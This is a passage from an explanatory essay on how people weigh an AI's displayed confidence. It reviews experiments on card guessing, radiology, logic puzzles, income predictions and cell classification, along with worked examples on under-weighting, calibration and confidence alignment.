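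For example, suppose each pile has five more or five fewer red cards than b implies. In the group with cards biased away from the AI's confidence, take a pile with 20 red cards and b = 0.23. On average, about 12 of the 21 visible cards are red, so the player wrongly guesses red. The AI's 23% points clearly to black, which gives her a good reason to switch. In the group with cards biased toward the AI's confidence, almost all the visible cards from the same pile are black, so she correctly guesses black. Wrong first guesses in that group come from piles closer to an even split. For a pile with 30 red cards and b = 0.54, about 15 of the 21 visible cards are red, so the player again wrongly guesses red, but this time the AI also favors red.

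Players who kept their first guess unless b pointed clearly the other way would therefore have corrected more mistakes in the first of these groups. The researchers did find that the AI disagreed with players' first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, and they suggest that this gave players more chances to learn a better guess. That is an advantage of an adviser whose errors differ from one's own, but it isn't the same as having the confidences in the right order.

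The corrected AI gives a cleaner comparison, because its players saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group and only b differed. The correction closed about 80% of the gap in maximum alignment error between the two groups with biased cards, and about 73% of the gap in expected alignment error. If players' performance had improved in proportion, the advantage after wrong first guesses would have been at least 0.11. The estimate was 0.02. Performance need not improve in exact proportion, but a difference this large suggests that most of the 0.15 advantage came from the cards.

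Even the 0.02 might not be due to alignment alone, because the corrected number also depended on the player's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that a finer correction, or one based on more data, would have a larger effect. This is possible but untested.

The theorem on approximate alignment doesn't explain the large advantage either, because the best monotone policy was almost equally accurate across the groups, while players' accuracy differed more. Alignment could still matter by making a good rule easier to learn, but players had little chance to learn one in 24 rounds.

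### How much weight people give the model

A person who follows a monotone rule with an aligned model can still decide badly by giving b too much or too little weight. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing the model's confidence made people switch to its prediction at more sensible times but didn't make their final predictions significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate in every band of confidence, so even when it was unsure, participants' own judgment was less accurate. Switching would have helped when the model's confidence was high, but participants seldom disagreed with it then.

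The best evidence about experts comes from a study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful private information. The AI's probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

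The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, since their stated probabilities moved toward them. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved diagnoses when the radiologists were unsure, but worsened them when the radiologists were confident. A Bayesian with correct beliefs can't do worse on average by seeing more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

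Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how people might combine an AI prediction with their own view. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view and treated its prediction as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray. The first error alone would only have reduced the benefit of AI assistance, since Agarwal and colleagues prove that assistance still always improves diagnoses in that case. The second error makes assistance harmful in some cases.

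Take again two equally good forecasters with an error correlation of 0.5 and a prior of 0.5. Suppose that the radiologist multiplies her odds and the AI's as if they were independent, but uses only the square root of the AI's odds because she gives it half the proper weight:

| Radiologist alone (h) | AI (b) | Her probability after seeing b | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
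| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In the first row, a confident AI moves an unsure radiologist most of the way to the right answer, while in the second, an unsure AI moves a confident radiologist away from it. Both rows match the pattern in the experiment.

In this example, her rule is monotone, and the model is perfectly aligned with her because the correct probability rises with both h and b. Neither a monotone rule nor alignment prevents this mistake. To avoid it, she would have to know how strongly the AI's errors are related to her own.

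Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own information properly. If they did, many more cases should go to a radiologist who also sees the AI's prediction. These conclusions account for the cost of radiologists' time as well as the quality of the diagnosis.

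### Should the displayed confidence be calibrated?

If people give a model too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might help them. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it really was. In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez described this as a puzzle that lacked a theoretical explanation, which partly motivated them to develop one.

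A simple explanation is that people underweight the model's prediction. Suppose a doctor's confidence is 0.35, a calibrated model's is 0.7, the prior is 0.5 and the two are independent given the outcome. The correct probability is then 0.56, which is above the treatment threshold of c = 0.5, so she should treat. If she uses only the square root of the model's odds, she gets 0.45 and doesn't treat. If the model instead displays 0.84, whose odds are the square of the odds of 0.7, the same mistake gives her 0.56, and she correctly treats.

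Alignment doesn't explain this benefit, because exaggerating the model's confidences doesn't change alignment if their order stays the same. The exaggeration helps by compensating for a mistake in how people weight the model's confidence, so the benefit depends on how they use the number. Exaggeration would make a doctor who already gave the model its proper weight too confident in the model, and would do the same to a clerk who acted on b alone.

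Based on an experiment with logic puzzles, Fregosi and colleagues argue that exaggerated confidence is risky. Seeing the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 when it was "miscalibrated". But they apply these labels to single answers, calling an answer calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated in the opposite cases. A model that is right in exactly 90% of the cases where it states 0.9 would therefore still count as miscalibrated in the other 10%.

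The experiment therefore compares puzzles where the label pointed people to the right decision with puzzles where it pointed them to the wrong one. People follow confident advice more readily, so they were bound to do better on the first set. For wrong answers, "miscalibrated" just means "given with high confidence", so the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of confidence. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

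The result does show that trusting an AI more as its confidence rises can lead to worse decisions when confidence is a poor guide. When the AI suggested a right answer with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. Participants who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up for the AI's wrong answer when its confidence was high than when it was low. But this isn't evidence against the kind of exaggeration that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou studied, which can make a model look more certain without making its confidence a worse guide to which answers are right.

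### People's own confidence changes too

People's confidence changes as they work with a model, but the theory of alignment treats h as something the decision maker brings to the case, independent of how the model states its confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people each made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own first predictions moved closer to the AI's average, and part of this change remained when they worked alone again.

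The paper calls this "confidence alignment", which here refers only to people's average level of confidence, not to whether probabilities are in the right order. It happened whether participants made the final decision, shared it with the AI or only watched the AI decide. It was weaker for people who learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In the last stage, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

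Participants' accuracy didn't rise with their confidence. On their own they were right about 64% of the time throughout, so most of them had no good reason to become as confident as an AI that was right 80% of the time. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and within this group, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's were worse calibrated. The more accurate participants were slightly more confident at the start (correlation 0.17), but this relationship had almost disappeared by the end (0.03). No comparison group made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to these changes.

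A less confident AI can have the opposite effect. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged white blood cells. Each made 100 judgments with feedback, 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each, and 180 alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given that it was right about 94% of the time. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%, and a third saw only labels.

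Only the original probabilities improved people's calibration. The study measured calibration error as the average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. This error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the original probabilities and hardly changed in the other two groups. But the original probabilities were less well calibrated than the recalibrated ones, with an error of 0.036 against 0.005.

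The likely reason is that the novices were right only about 70% of the time but often gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and the cautious AI showed them a level of certainty that better suited their ability. They seem to have become more cautious in general rather than learned which cells were harder to judge. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups, and the group with the cautious AI didn't improve more than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

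A general change of this kind can leave alignment intact, because it doesn't necessarily change the order of a person's confidence levels. But it does make a correction based on her earlier reports out of date.

The experiment tested people without the AI, so it doesn't show which display would have led to the best decisions with it. The paper notes that helping people decide and teaching them can conflict, because an AI that looks more certain may improve decisions made with its help, while one that looks less certain may be a better teacher. It recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching. The novices were all tested within the same session, so the experiment also doesn't show how long their improvement lasts.
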